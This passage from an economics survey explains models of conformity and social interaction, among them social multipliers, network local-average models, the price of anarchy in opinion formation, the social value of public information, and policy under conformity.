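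The employer could also change the pay. Suppose βh is 0 and the office is at the short-shift equilibrium. A bonus that raises βh to 0.2 increases the share on the long shift from 7% to 18%, and when the bonus ends the share falls back to 7%. A bonus that raises βh to 0.3 increases the share to 97%, and when it ends the share settles at 93%. Only the larger bonus has a lasting effect, though someone who had seen how little the smaller one achieved could mistake it for a waste.

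These calculations assume that everyone has the same leaning and that one average applies to the whole group. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (Volpe, 2026) extends the model to groups that influence each other differently.

### The social multiplier

Even when there is only one equilibrium, a small change in incentives can affect a group more than it affects one person. Suppose βJ is 0.5 and the office is evenly split. If the employer offers one worker alone a bonus that raises her βh from 0 to 0.1, her chance of taking the long shift rises from 50% to 55%. If the employer offers it to everyone, the share first rises to 55%. That makes the long shift more socially attractive, so the share rises to 57%, then 59%, and settles at about 60%. The group's response is twice the individual's, so the social multiplier is 2.

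In general the multiplier is

1 / (1 − s), where s = βJ(1 − m²)

and s is the amount by which a person's expected choice rises for each unit increase in the average. Özgür (2010), in *Local Interactions*, points out that the multiplier can become as large as one likes when s is close to 1. In the table above, it is about 1.7 at the short-shift equilibrium when βh is 0, 2.2 when βh is 0.1 and 7.6 when βh is 0.2. A group's growing sensitivity to small incentives may therefore be a sign that it is about to tip.

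In the smoking study, the multiplier arose only because conformity held back a student whose friends had not changed. In an evenly split office, both shifts are equally far from the average, so conformity doesn't hold back a worker who gets a bonus alone. When everyone gets the bonus, conformity adds to its effect. Without a taste for conformity, the share would have stopped at 55%.

A multiplier might explain why behaviour differs so much between places that look alike. Özgür describes a study by Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (1996), which found that observable local differences explained less than 30% of the variation in crime rates across American cities and New York precincts. In their model, some people always commit crimes, some never do and the rest copy a neighbour. If a fraction π of people have fixed behaviour, the crime rate varies (2 − π)/π times as much from city to city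 as it would if everyone decided independently. This ratio is 3 if half of people have fixed behaviour and 19 if only a tenth do.

The three economists argue that only such influence can account for the gap. But differences they could not observe, such as the quality of local policing, could also explain it. Özgür adds that when places differ in unobserved ways, researchers may be unable to tell whether a large multiplier has magnified small differences or the places have settled at different equilibria.

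### Which equilibrium is better

Brock and Durlauf prove that if h is positive, the equilibrium with a positive average gives each person higher expected utility than the one with a negative average. If h is negative, the ranking reverses, and if h is zero, the two are equally good. The better equilibrium is the one in which conformity pulls people toward the choice most of them already favour.

With β = 1, J = 1.5 and h = 0.1, expected utility is 0.17 units higher in the long-shift office, slightly less than the typical worker's 0.2-unit preference for the long shift.

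The ranking applies to a worker who does not yet know her random taste. A worker who would take the short shift whatever her colleagues did is about 2.7 units worse off in the long-shift office, where very few others take it. Moving to the better equilibrium would therefore raise average utility but harm some workers.

Brock and Durlauf also compare these equilibria with the choices of a planner who maximizes the sum of everyone's utility. Under the quadratic loss, the planner would choose the better equilibrium and would not want more agreement, even though each worker ignores how her shift affects her colleagues' conformity losses.

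Suppose 93 of 100 workers in an office take the long shift. If the long shift counts as +1 and the alternative as −1, the average choice is 0.86. If one more worker joins the majority, the average rises slightly, which helps the majority and hurts the minority. Members of the majority are only 0.14 from the average, while members of the minority are 1.86 away, so under a quadratic loss each minority member loses about thirteen times as much as each majority member gains. The majority is also about thirteen times as large, so the gains and losses cancel. This always happens in a large group, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The planner can therefore help by moving the office from the worse equilibrium to the better one, but has nothing to correct once it is there.

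This result depends on the form of the conformity loss. Brock and Durlauf also consider a social payoff of Jxm, which they call proportional spillovers. The squared gap can be rewritten as

−J(x − m)²/2 = Jxm − J(1 + m²)/2

The last part does not depend on the worker's own choice, so she behaves the same way under either form. But under proportional spillovers, her effects on others no longer cancel. When someone joins the majority, each of its members gains as much as each member of the minority loses, so the total gain exceeds the total loss because the majority is larger. The planner would act as if J were twice as large. With h at zero and βJ at 1.5, that would put 99.7% of the office on the same shift instead of 93%.

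Proportional spillovers suit choices such as joining a telephone network, where people benefit directly from others joining. The squared gap suits choices where people dislike standing out. Both models predict the same behaviour, so we cannot tell which is right from records of what people chose. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) shows that data can be good enough to predict how many people will respond to a subsidy, but not to calculate whether it makes them better off.

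### Why altruists may get stuck

A planner can move everyone at once, but people who each want the best for the group and decide one at a time may do worse than selfish people. In *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, Holehouse and Pollitt (2022) worked out how the model behaves over time when people reconsider at random moments and respond to the current average without looking ahead.

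In a finite group, chance eventually carries people past the tipping point, even from an equilibrium that looks stable, but the average wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. In one example, a group of 50 people with βJ = 1.5 and a slight shared leaning towards one choice needs about 1,289 units of time to approach its long-run pattern, in which the better choice is more likely. One unit is roughly how long a person takes to make a change that is clearly in her interest, so if that takes a month, the group needs more than a century.

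Holehouse and Pollitt then consider altruists, who weigh the effect of each choice on everyone's utility. The model uses proportional spillovers, so complete altruism has the same effect as doubling J. Altruists agree on a choice sooner and depart from it less often, which helps them if they have picked the better one. But they cannot tell in advance which choice is better, and if they settle on the worse one they take far longer to leave it. That time grows roughly exponentially with the degree of altruism. For the group of 50, a rough calculation suggests complete altruism makes it more than a trillion times longer.

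The argument would not apply to people whose discomfort grows with the square of the gap, because their effects on each other cancel and altruists would behave like everyone else. It also assumes that people never plan together. If fifty altruists could agree to switch on the same day, they would not need to wait for chance.

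## What happens when each person follows her own circle?

In most of the models so far, everyone in the office follows the same average. But people mostly compare themselves with the few people they know, and those people have other friends. Someone's habits can therefore affect people she has never met.

Ushchev and Zenou study this in a 2020 *Journal of Economic Theory* paper. They call their model the local-average model because each person's reference point is the average choice of her own friends.

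### From friends' averages to everyone's ideals

A person's utility in this model is

U = αx − x²/2 − (θ/2)(x − x̄)²

Here x is her choice, such as how many hours she studies each evening, and x̄ is the average among her friends. The first two terms are her private utility, which is highest when x equals α, so α is her ideal. The last term is the quadratic conformity loss. At her best choice, studying slightly longer neither raises nor lowers her utility:

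α − x − θ(x − x̄) = 0

Solving for x gives the same best reply as in the first section, with λ = θ/(1 + θ):

x = (1 − λ)α + λx̄

Suppose Ada is friends with Ben and Cleo, who don't know each other, so the network is a star with Ada at its centre. Ada's ideal is 120 minutes of study, Ben's and Cleo's are 60 minutes each, and θ is 1, so λ is one half. In equilibrium, Ada studies for 100 minutes and the other two for 80 minutes each.

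Half of Ada's choice comes from her own ideal and half from Ben's and Cleo's choices. Their choices come half from their own ideals, so those ideals together contribute a weight of one quarter to Ada's choice. The other half of their choices follows Ada's, so her own ideal gains another one eighth, and so on. The weights add up to two thirds for Ada's ideal and one third for Ben's and Cleo's together.

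The same reasoning works in any network:

x = (1 − λ)(a₀ + λa₁ + λ²a₂ + λ³a₃ + …)

Here a₀ is a person's own ideal and a₁ is the average ideal of her friends. a₂ is the average ideal of the people reached by going to a random friend and then to a random friend of that friend, who may be the person herself. Later terms use longer paths. Since the weights add up to one, nobody chooses more than the highest ideal or less than the lowest. If everyone has the same ideal, they all choose it, whatever the network looks like.

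Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2021), in *Discord and Harmony in Networks*, give the example of people arranged in a circle, half with an ideal of +1 and half with an ideal of −1. Those at the border between the two camps choose something close to zero, which is far from their ideals but near their neighbours' choices. Those deep inside a camp stay closer to their ideals but still move a little towards the other side.

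There is always exactly one equilibrium, for the same reason as in the last month of the model with habits. If all of a person's friends change their choices by an hour, her best reply changes by only λ hours, and λ is always below one.

### Repeated averaging of opinions

Researchers who study how opinions spread use nearly the same formula. In DeGroot's 1974 model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their friends' opinions, and under fairly general conditions they end up agreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen added a fixed private opinion that each person keeps including in the average, so disagreement can last.

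Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, point out that someone who follows Friedkin and Johnsen's rule is choosing the opinion z that minimizes

(z − s)² + Σ wⱼ(z − zⱼ)²

where s is her private opinion, zⱼ is a friend's stated opinion and wⱼ is the weight she gives that friend. Repeated averaging is therefore a series of best replies, and it leads to the game's only equilibrium.

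In the local-average model, each person divides a total weight of θ equally among her friends. If each friend instead has a weight of 1, a person with two friends puts two thirds of her total weight on them and a person with nine puts nine tenths, so people with more friends conform more.

Galeotti and colleagues also note that the equilibrium is an average of the opinions people would hold at the start of DeGroot's process, after one round, after two rounds and so on, with each round counting λ times as much as the one before. A stronger taste for conformity gives more weight to the later rounds, when opinions have mixed for longer.

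### When people care almost only about matching

As λ approaches one, Ada, Ben and Cleo all end up studying for an hour and a half. The plain average of their ideals is only an hour and twenty minutes. The common choice is higher because each ideal counts in proportion to the person's number of friends, and Ada has two:

(2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/4 = 1.5

To see why, multiply each person's choice by her number of friends and add up the results. Call this total T, and call the same total for ideals A. A person's number of friends times x̄ is just the sum of her friends' choices. When we add these sums over everyone, each person's choice appears once for every friend she has, which gives T again. The best replies therefore imply

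T = (1 − λ)A + λT

so T equals A however strong the taste for conformity is. When λ is close to one, everyone makes nearly the same choice, and only the link-weighted average of the ideals keeps T equal to A.

This depends on friendship being mutual. If Ben and Cleo followed Ada but she ignored them, she would study for two hours, and as λ approached one they would too. In *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, Golub and Morris (2020) show that, in general, a person's weight depends on how much others want to match her, both directly and through other people.

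Golub and Morris also consider people who try to match both an uncertain fact and each other. If one person's information is much worse than everyone else's, the whole group can settle near what she expected before she learned anything, even when the others have very good information.

If everyone has the same number of friends, T is a multiple of the group's total effort, so the equation T = A also implies that a stronger taste for conformity cannot change that total. Ushchev and Zenou give the example of five people in a circle with ideals from 1 to 5. The five people's choices always add up to 15, because the increases at the low end exactly offset the decreases at the high end.

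In the star, total study time is 240 minutes without conformity and rises towards 270 as conformity strengthens, because the person with the most friends has the highest ideal. If Ada's ideal were one hour and the others' ideals were two hours, the total would fall from 300 minutes towards 270.

### Up and then down

As the taste for conformity grows, a person's choice can first rise and then fall. Suppose Ada's ideal is still two hours, but Ben's is an hour and a half and Cleo's is half an hour.

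| Taste for conformity θ | Ada (minutes) | Ben (minutes) | Cleo (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 1/3 | 108 | 94.5 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 65 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 78.2 |
| 9 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 85.4 |

Ben's only friend, Ada, studies longer than he would like to, so a mild taste for conformity makes him study more. But as that taste grows, Ada studies less to be closer to Cleo, and Ben then studies less to stay close to Ada.

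Ushchev and Zenou prove that this rise and fall happens whenever a person's ideal is below the average ideal of her friends but not below the link-weighted average of the whole network. With the inequalities reversed, her choice falls and then rises. In a chain of 13 people, they find that the middle person's choice follows an S-shaped curve.

If only one person becomes more conformist, everyone's choice moves in the same direction, up if she was below her friends' average and down if she was above it. If everyone becomes more conformist at once, some of the changes push Ben's choice up and others push it down.

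### A new friendship can make everyone do less

One might expect Ben and Cleo to study more if they became friends, since they would have more company. Ushchev and Zenou's example shows that the opposite can happen. Ada's ideal is two hours, Ben's is one hour and Cleo's is half an hour. With θ at 1, the new friendship has these effects:

| | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95 | 90 |
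| Ben | 77.5 | 66 |
| Cleo | 62.5 | 54 |

Ben used to compare himself only with Ada. Now he also compares himself with Cleo, who studies less than Ada, so his reference point falls. The same happens to Cleo. Ada has made no new friends, but her two friends now study less, so she does too.

In general, a new friendship lowers everyone's choice if each of the two new friends does less than the average of the other's existing friends. It raises everyone's choice if each does more than that average, as when Ada's ideal is half an hour and the others' are one hour and two hours. If one does more and the other less, the effect on the group is unclear.

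Ushchev and Zenou apply this to crime. They argue that the police should break the link between the two most active offenders, which the police can identify from criminal records without knowing who else is friends with whom. That seems too strong, because if both offenders have many other friends who are nearly as active, losing one friend hardly changes either one's reference point. Separating two less active offenders, whose other friends commit no crimes, could reduce crime more.

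### When the sum of friends' choices matters

Much of the theory of networks uses a different model, in which friends make effort more worthwhile instead of making it uncomfortable to be different. In the local-aggregate model, utility is

U = αx − x²/2 + θx × (sum of friends' choices)

and the best reply is

x = α + θ × (sum of friends' choices)

When a person responds to her friends' total effort, an extra friend who makes any effort leads her to do more, so new friendships never reduce anyone's effort. If her number of friends doubles and their average effort stays the same, the social part of her effort doubles too. In the local-average model, her effort wouldn't change.

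In the local-aggregate equilibrium, each person's choice is also a weighted sum of ideals along paths in the network, but the weights no longer add up to one. They grow with the number of paths, so well-connected people do more even if everyone has the same ideal. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* shows that each person's choice equals her Katz–Bonacich centrality, a standard measure of position in the network.

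This feedback can raise people's efforts without limit. In a group of five mutual friends who each have an ideal of 1, each person chooses 1/(1 − 4θ). That is 5 when θ is 0.2, but when θ reaches 0.25, no equilibrium exists.

Ushchev and Zenou compare the two models in a network of eleven offenders, in which one person connects two groups of five. Everyone's ideal is 1 and θ is 0.2.

| | Local-aggregate model | Local-average model |
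|---|---|---|
| Total crime at first | 91.67 | 11 |
| After the connecting person leaves | 50 | 10 |
| If everyone's ideal falls to 0.7 instead | 64.17 | 7.7 |

They conclude that policies aimed at key individuals suit the local-aggregate model and policies aimed at the whole group suit the local-average model. The example supports the claim about individuals more than the one about groups, since lowering everyone's ideal cuts crime by 30% in both models. It also understates how much one person can matter in the local-average model, because it gives everyone the same ideal. In the first star, Ben and Cleo would each drop from 80 minutes of study to 60 if Ada left.

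The right model for an activity depends on why friends matter. Two people who train for a race together may each benefit more when the other works hard, while someone who dresses up for dinner may only want to look like the other guests.

### People who want to be different

Ushchev and Zenou also let θ be negative, so that a person gains from being far from her friends' average. With θ at −1/3, two friends with ideals of 2 and 1.5 hours study for 2.5 hours and 1 hour, respectively. If the second friend's ideal is only 1 hour, the gap widens until the first studies for 3 hours and the second not at all.

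There is still only one equilibrium if θ is above −1/2. Below that, even identical people can end up behaving differently. If two friends both have an ideal of one hour and θ is −2/3, they may each study for one hour, or one may study for three hours and the other for none. Studying for one hour each is unstable, because if one friend studies slightly more, the other studies less, which makes the first study even more. If θ is below −1, the gain from being different grows faster than the loss from moving away from one's ideal, so there is no best choice and no equilibrium.

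Groups that mix conformists and rebels may never settle down. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) considers conformists, who want to do what most of their friends do; rebels, who want to do what fewest of their friends do; and stubborn people, who never change. If a conformist and a rebel are each other's only friends and must choose between two hats, one of them will always want to switch. An equilibrium exists if every conformist has enough conformist or stubborn friends, but may not exist if there are many friendships between conformists and rebels.

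### Choosing one's friends

So far the network has been fixed, but people who dislike being different can also change their friends. Ushchev and Zenou suppose that some people have a high ideal and others a low one, and that making or ending a friendship costs nothing. In the local-aggregate model, everyone becomes friends with everyone else. In the local-average model, the two types separate completely, because each person can then choose her ideal and still match all her friends. Even one friend of the other type would create a gap between her ideal and her friends' average.

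Unlike Akerlof's classes, which separate because of where people started, these groups separate because people's ideals differ. But the model doesn't explain why anyone wants friends. A person with no friends is just as well off as one surrounded by people like herself. The groups form only because Ushchev and Zenou assume that two people who are indifferent about becoming friends will do so.

In *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks*, Bolletta and Pin (2024) give each friendship a fixed value. People choose their friends and then state an opinion that lies between their own view and their friends' average. That opinion becomes their own view in the next period, when they choose friends again.

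When each person follows her own circle, a society can reach agreement, split permanently, or split for a while before agreeing. A temporary split can happen because people sometimes drop a friend with similar views to join a more close-knit group, which leaves nobody holding views in the middle.

When views are evenly spread at first and the population is very large, the outcome depends on how many friendships separate the two most distant people in the initial network. If the number is three or fewer, everyone comes to agree. If it is five or more, the society eventually breaks up, even though a chain of friends connects everyone at first. If it is four, any of the three outcomes is possible.

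Friendships and effort can also reinforce each other. Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, model people for whom the sum of their friends' efforts matters. In this model, two people invest more in their friendship the harder they both work, and a stronger friendship makes them work harder. Sadler and Golub (2021), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, find that when people choose both their friends and their effort, stable networks often take one of two simple forms. Either people form overlapping cliques, or a less popular person's friends are also friends with the more popular people.

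## Are the resulting equilibria good for the people in them?

When Ada decides how long to study, her choice shifts Ben's reference point, but she ignores whether that helps or hurts him. This makes most equilibria inefficient. How much people lose and what anyone could do about it depend on features of the conformity loss that we can't infer from their choices.

### Taxes and subsidies in a circle of friends

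In the earlier star example, Ada is friends with Ben and Cleo, who don't know each other. Ada's ideal is 120 minutes of study, Ben's and Cleo's are 60 minutes each, and θ is 1. In equilibrium, Ada studies for 100 minutes and the others for 80 each.

To find the first best, let A be Ada's hours and B the hours of each of her friends. If Ada studies slightly longer, her own utility changes at the rate 2 − A − (A − B). She also moves further from Ben and from Cleo, each of whom loses at the rate A − B. At the first best these effects add up to zero:

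2 − A − 3(A − B) = 0

If Ben studies slightly longer, his own utility changes at the rate 1 − B + (A − B). He also brings Ada's reference point closer to her, but only half as fast, because Cleo supplies the other half of it:

1 − B + (A − B) + (A − B)/2 = 0

The solution is about 87 minutes for Ada and 76 for each of the others. The sum of their utilities rises from 2.67 to 2.73.

A planner who knew everyone's ideal could bring this about by charging or paying each person for her effect on her friends. Ushchev and Zenou show that the right subsidy per hour is

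θ × the sum, over her friends, of (her share in the friend's reference point) × (the friend's choice − the friend's reference point)

with all choices at their first-best levels. A negative result is a tax. Ada pays a tax of 0.36 per hour, and Ben and Cleo each receive a subsidy of 0.09.

(Ushchev and Zenou print 1.5 hours for Ada and 1.33 for each friend, with a tax of 0.33 and subsidies of 0.17. Those figures overlook the fact that Ben and Cleo each supply only half of Ada's reference point. They add up to 4.17 hours, although the paper proves that first-best choices always have the same total as the ideals, which is 4. They also give a slightly lower total utility, 2.722 instead of 2.727.)

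Ben and Cleo study less than before, even though they now receive a subsidy. Ada cuts her hours so much that the fall in their reference point outweighs the extra reward.

In the conformity model, the planner taxes Ada because she studies more than her friends. If her ideal were half an hour, the planner would subsidize her and tax Ben and Cleo. If friends made study more productive instead of making it uncomfortable to be different, extra effort would always help one's friends. The planner would then subsidize everyone and give the best-connected person the largest subsidy.

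A strong taste for conformity can lead everyone to err in the same direction. As θ grows without limit, Ada, Ben and Cleo all approach 90 minutes of study, because Ada's ideal counts double. The planner would choose 80 minutes for each of them, the plain average of their ideals. Ushchev and Zenou prove that when the taste for conformity is strong enough, everybody does too much if better-connected people have higher ideals, and too little if they have lower ones.

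There is nothing to correct when everyone has the same ideal. The effects can also cancel. Suppose Ada's ideal is 75 minutes, Ben's is 90 and Cleo's is 60. Ada then studies for exactly the average of Ben's and Cleo's times, so a small change by either of them hardly affects her, and any change she makes helps one of them as much as it hurts the other.

### Who pays for the improvement

Moving to the first best doesn't help everyone. Leaving taxes aside, Ada's utility falls from 1.89 to 1.83, while Ben's and Cleo's each rise from 0.39 to 0.45. The tax would make Ada's loss much larger. But total utility rises, so if the planner returned each person's tax as a fixed payment, Ben and Cleo could each give Ada 0.03 units and all three would be better off than in equilibrium.

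Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study when a planner can do this in a much wider class of games. In their scheme, taxes and subsidies always add up to zero and nobody ends up worse off than before. People who can leave a group have good reason to ask for that guarantee. Without it, Ada might find other friends. The paper also identifies a paradox in which a planner who gives extra weight to one person's welfare may make it impossible to benefit anyone.

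### The same choices with different welfare

In a large office where everyone's loss from not conforming is her squared distance from the same average, the equilibrium needs no correction. As in the choice between two shifts, when a worker moves the average, the gains to some colleagues equal the losses to others. This holds because the loss is quadratic. With an absolute loss, the net effect on others depends on how many people are on each side of the average, not how far away they are.

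Suppose instead that each worker minds her average squared distance from every colleague. Her best reply is unchanged, as the first section explained, so everyone behaves as before. But the squared gap between two workers now lowers the utility of both, and each considers only her own loss. The planner counts both losses and so wants everyone to behave as if θ were twice as large.

In the office with ideals spread evenly from zero to ten hours and θ at 1, each worker moves halfway from their ideal to the average in equilibrium, so hours range from 2.5 to 7.5. If people care about their distance from the average, a planner would not change these choices. If they care about their distance from each colleague, the planner would have everyone move two thirds of the way, so that hours ranged from about 3.3 to 6.7. The average loss per worker, private and social combined, would then fall from 3.13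 to 2.78.

Data on working hours could not establish which planner is right. A researcher would have to find out whether people mind when their colleagues' hours differ from each other, as well as when their own hours differ from their colleagues', perhaps by asking how much they would pay to join an office where hours vary less.

### How much can selfish choice cost?

The loss in the last example fell by exactly one ninth, so the equilibrium loss was 9/8 of the lowest possible total loss. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy. Bindel and colleagues prove that it never exceeds 9/8 when the loss from differing with a friend is proportional to the squared distance between them and friends give each other equal weight.

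Two people are enough to reach the limit, one with an ideal of 0 and the other with an ideal of 1. Each person's loss is the squared distance between her choice and her ideal, plus w times the squared gap between the two choices.

| Weight on the gap w | Gap in equilibrium | Gap at the first best | Cost in equilibrium | Cost at the first best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 1.07 |
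| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.476 | 1.04 |

The welfare loss in equilibrium is greatest when w, the weight people put on conformity, is neither small nor large. People stay too far apart when w is small, but the distance hardly bothers them. As w grows, the distance bothers them more but also shrinks, so they lose little when w is large because they are already close together.

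The ratio cannot exceed 2 in any network of this kind. Let P be the sum of everyone's squared distances from their ideals, and let D be the weighted sum of the squared gaps between friends, counting each friendship once. The full cost is P + 2D, because each gap affects both friends. People who each minimize their own cost end up minimizing P + D. The equilibrium cost is at most twice the equilibrium value of P + D, which is no higher than its value at the first best. That value is in turn no higher than the full cost at the first best, so the equilibrium cost is at most twice the first-best cost.

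Bindel and colleagues derive the 9/8 bound by splitting any set of ideals into separate patterns of disagreement, such as one half of the network against the other. Each pattern shrinks independently of the others and behaves like a pair of people with some weight w. Since the equilibrium for any such pair is at most an eighth worse than the optimum, the same limit holds for any mixture of patterns.

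The limit depends on the shape of the losses. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2025), in *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?*, consider people whose private loss and conformity loss both grow with the same power of distance. The worst possible ratio is about 1.19 for a power of 3/2, 1.125 for a power of 2 and 1.09 for a power of 3. It approaches 2 as the power falls to 1. They also prove that steeper losses cannot remove the problem altogether, because for any smooth convex loss, selfish choice raises the total loss by about 6% in some network. These figures stay the same when people hold opinions on several connected topics.

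The bound of one eighth on the extra loss leaves out the worst cases in this literature because it assumes that the two losses have the same shape. In Akerlof's office example their shapes differ, and everyone can get stuck at eight hours. Nobody would lose anything at the first best, so the ratio of the equilibrium loss to the first-best loss is not finite.

### When influence runs one way

The bound also fails when friends don't give each other equal weight. In the star with Ada at the centre, Ada makes up all of Ben's reference point, but he makes up only half of hers. Compared with everyone having their ideal and no conformity loss, the three friends lose 0.333 units in equilibrium and 0.273 at the first best, a ratio of 11/9.

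The inefficiency can be far larger when many people follow one celebrity. Suppose that a thousand people have an ideal of 0 and all follow one person with an ideal of 1, who follows nobody. If followers give equal weight to the loss from leaving their own ideal and the loss from differing from the celebrity, each chooses one half and bears a loss of one half, for a total of 500. If the celebrity moved to 0, she would lose 1 and her followers' total loss would fall from 500 to 0, but she has no reason to move because she follows nobody.

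Bindel and colleagues show that the total cost falls sharply if the celebrity follows just one of her thousand fans. She then moves to two thirds and the fans move to one third, which reduces the total cost from 500 to about 222. The new link helps by moving the equilibrium, even though it adds the celebrity's disagreement with that fan to the total and can never lower the cost of the first best.

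This can happen even when no one is famous. In a hierarchy where each person has eight direct followers and everyone but the person at the top has an ideal of 0, the ratio grows without limit as layers are added. It can also happen with only two people, if they care about their own ideals to very different degrees. Suppose Ben follows Ada, and Ada barely minds what she wears. She could spare Ben a good deal of discomfort with almost no discomfort to herself, but she never does because she doesn't follow him.

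If attention is balanced, so that everyone follows as many people as follow her, the ratio is at most one more than the largest number of people anyone follows. In a ring where each person follows the next, it approaches 2 as the ring grows. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (2016) extends the guarantee beyond perfectly balanced networks, but also gives an example that narrowly violates the new conditions and in which the ratio has no limit. So a planner who wants to know whether conformity is doing serious harm should probably look first at how unequal attention is.

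### When better public information does harm

So far, each person has known her own ideal. Suppose instead that an office takes on a new project and nobody knows how many hours a day it needs. Each worker has a private estimate, and the manager announces another. Each worker wants to work the right number of hours, but also to keep the same hours as her colleagues.

A worker learns something about the project from the announcement. Because everybody has heard it, it is also a good guide to what her colleagues will do, so she gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

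Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, work out how much more. Let t be the right number of hours, and let the precision of an estimate be one divided by the variance of its error. The announcement has precision p and each private estimate has precision q. A worker's best reply is

x = (1 − λ) × her estimate of t + λ × the average she expects

Suppose that her colleagues put a weight k on their private estimates and 1 − k on the announcement. Their private errors average out, so she expects the average to be k times her estimate of t plus 1 − k times the announcement. Her estimate of t gives her private information its proper weight, q/(p + q). Her own weight on it is therefore (1 − λ + λk)q/(p + q). In equilibrium this must equal k, which gives

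k = (1 − λ)q / (p + (1 − λ)q)

A stronger wish to match lowers k, and the announcement gets the rest. The table sets q at 1 and λ at 3/4.

| Precision of the announcement | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared error in hours | Error with proper weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
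| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A vague announcement makes the office's hours less accurate than no announcement would, because everyone relies on it and so shares its error. The office does as well as it would without an announcement only when the announcement is at least half as precise as a private estimate.

Morris and Shin mainly apply their model to central banks, whose statements traders watch closely. They also say that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because people felt that errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

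Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on their paper, argues that the result actually favours openness. Better public information does harm only if

p/q < (2λ − 1)(1 − λ)

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, when λ is 3/4, and is zero or negative when λ is 1/2 or less. So the condition can hold only if the public estimate is at least eight times as noisy as a single person's private one. Svensson thinks this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on forecasting than any private firm, and cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts have been better than private ones.

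Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, welcomed Svensson's comment as opening a debate about how large the effect is. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger when the central bank can also respond through its policy, as central banks do in practice. Svensson's arithmetic therefore settles the question only for the original model.

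### Whether the wish to match is worth anything to society

There is a more basic reason to be careful in applying this result to conformity. In Morris and Shin's model, a person gains by being closer to the others than other people are. These gains are matched by equal losses for others, as among traders trying to guess each other's next move, so total utility depends only on how close everyone comes to t. Ordinary conformists don't compete in this way, and they can all be better off if they all move closer together.

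Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, provide a general way to tell such cases apart. They compare the weight that people put on matching the average with the weight a planner would want them to put on it. The planner in this comparison can tell people how to use their information but cannot pool it. Applying their formula to three kinds of loss that all produce the same behaviour, with λ at 3/4, gives these results:

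| What people mind | Weight they put on matching | Weight the planner wants | More precise announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 0.75 | 0.75 | Always helps |
| Average distance from each person | 0.75 | 0.86 | Always helps |
| Being further from the others than most people are | 0.75 | 0 | Can do harm |

All distances are squared. It is reasonable for ordinary conformists to rely on the manager's announcement, because if the manager is wrong, they are all wrong in the same way, whereas errors in their private estimates would also drive them apart.

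Angeletos and Pavan argue that a wish to match others can make a group volatile without being wasteful. In their example, investors whose projects are more profitable when others invest too react strongly to public news, and a planner would want them to react even more strongly. Angeletos and Pavan also identify cases in which any information, public or private, may do harm. This can happen when people would choose badly even if they knew everything, because better information then brings them closer to the wrong choice.

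### Why a tax may change nothing

Economists usually recommend a Pigovian tax for people who harm others, equal to the harm they cause. Conformity can stop this tax from working. Suppose everyone in a town drives ten hours a week, which is also everyone's ideal, and each hour causes pollution that lowers other people's total utility by 1. The private utility of driving x hours is −(x − 10)²/2, so it would be best if everyone drove nine hours.

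A tax of 1 per hour lowers each driver's ideal to nine hours. But if the drivers have Akerlof's absolute conformity loss with d = 2, any average between seven and eleven hours is now an equilibrium. That range includes ten, so nobody drives less until the tax exceeds 2. At a tax of 3, drivers who take the current average as given cut down to nine hours, and they would stay there if the tax then fell back to 1. A legal limit of nine hours would bring them to nine immediately.

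Ulph and Ulph (2018), in *Environmental Policy when Consumers Value Conformity*, reach similar conclusions with a model in which people have different ideals and follow a norm only if enough others do. Many people consume exactly the normal amount and don't respond to a tax unless the norm changes. Depending on the circumstances, the best tax may be zero, equal to the harm or greater than it. In some cases, a direct rule about quantities leaves people better off than no policy, while even the best tax would leave them worse off.

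This depends on the conformity loss being sharp enough to hold people exactly at the norm. Under a quadratic loss, a tax of 1 would bring the whole town to nine hours, though it might take a while. A uniform limit also restricts everyone equally, regardless of how much they need to drive, which is why economists tend to prefer taxes. A planner who sees a tax fail should therefore check whether people are clustered at a single amount of driving before giving up on taxes. If they are, a large temporary tax may work better than a small permanent one.

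### Would people pay to escape?

One possible test uses the office stuck at eight hours. A worker there would need to receive at least 2 units to move to ten hours alone, but she would give up as much as 2 units to have everyone move together.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this pattern among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They used experiments with real payments to measure how much the students valued their accounts. In the 2023 working-paper version, users wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, while other students kept using them. Yet they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for the same with Instagram.

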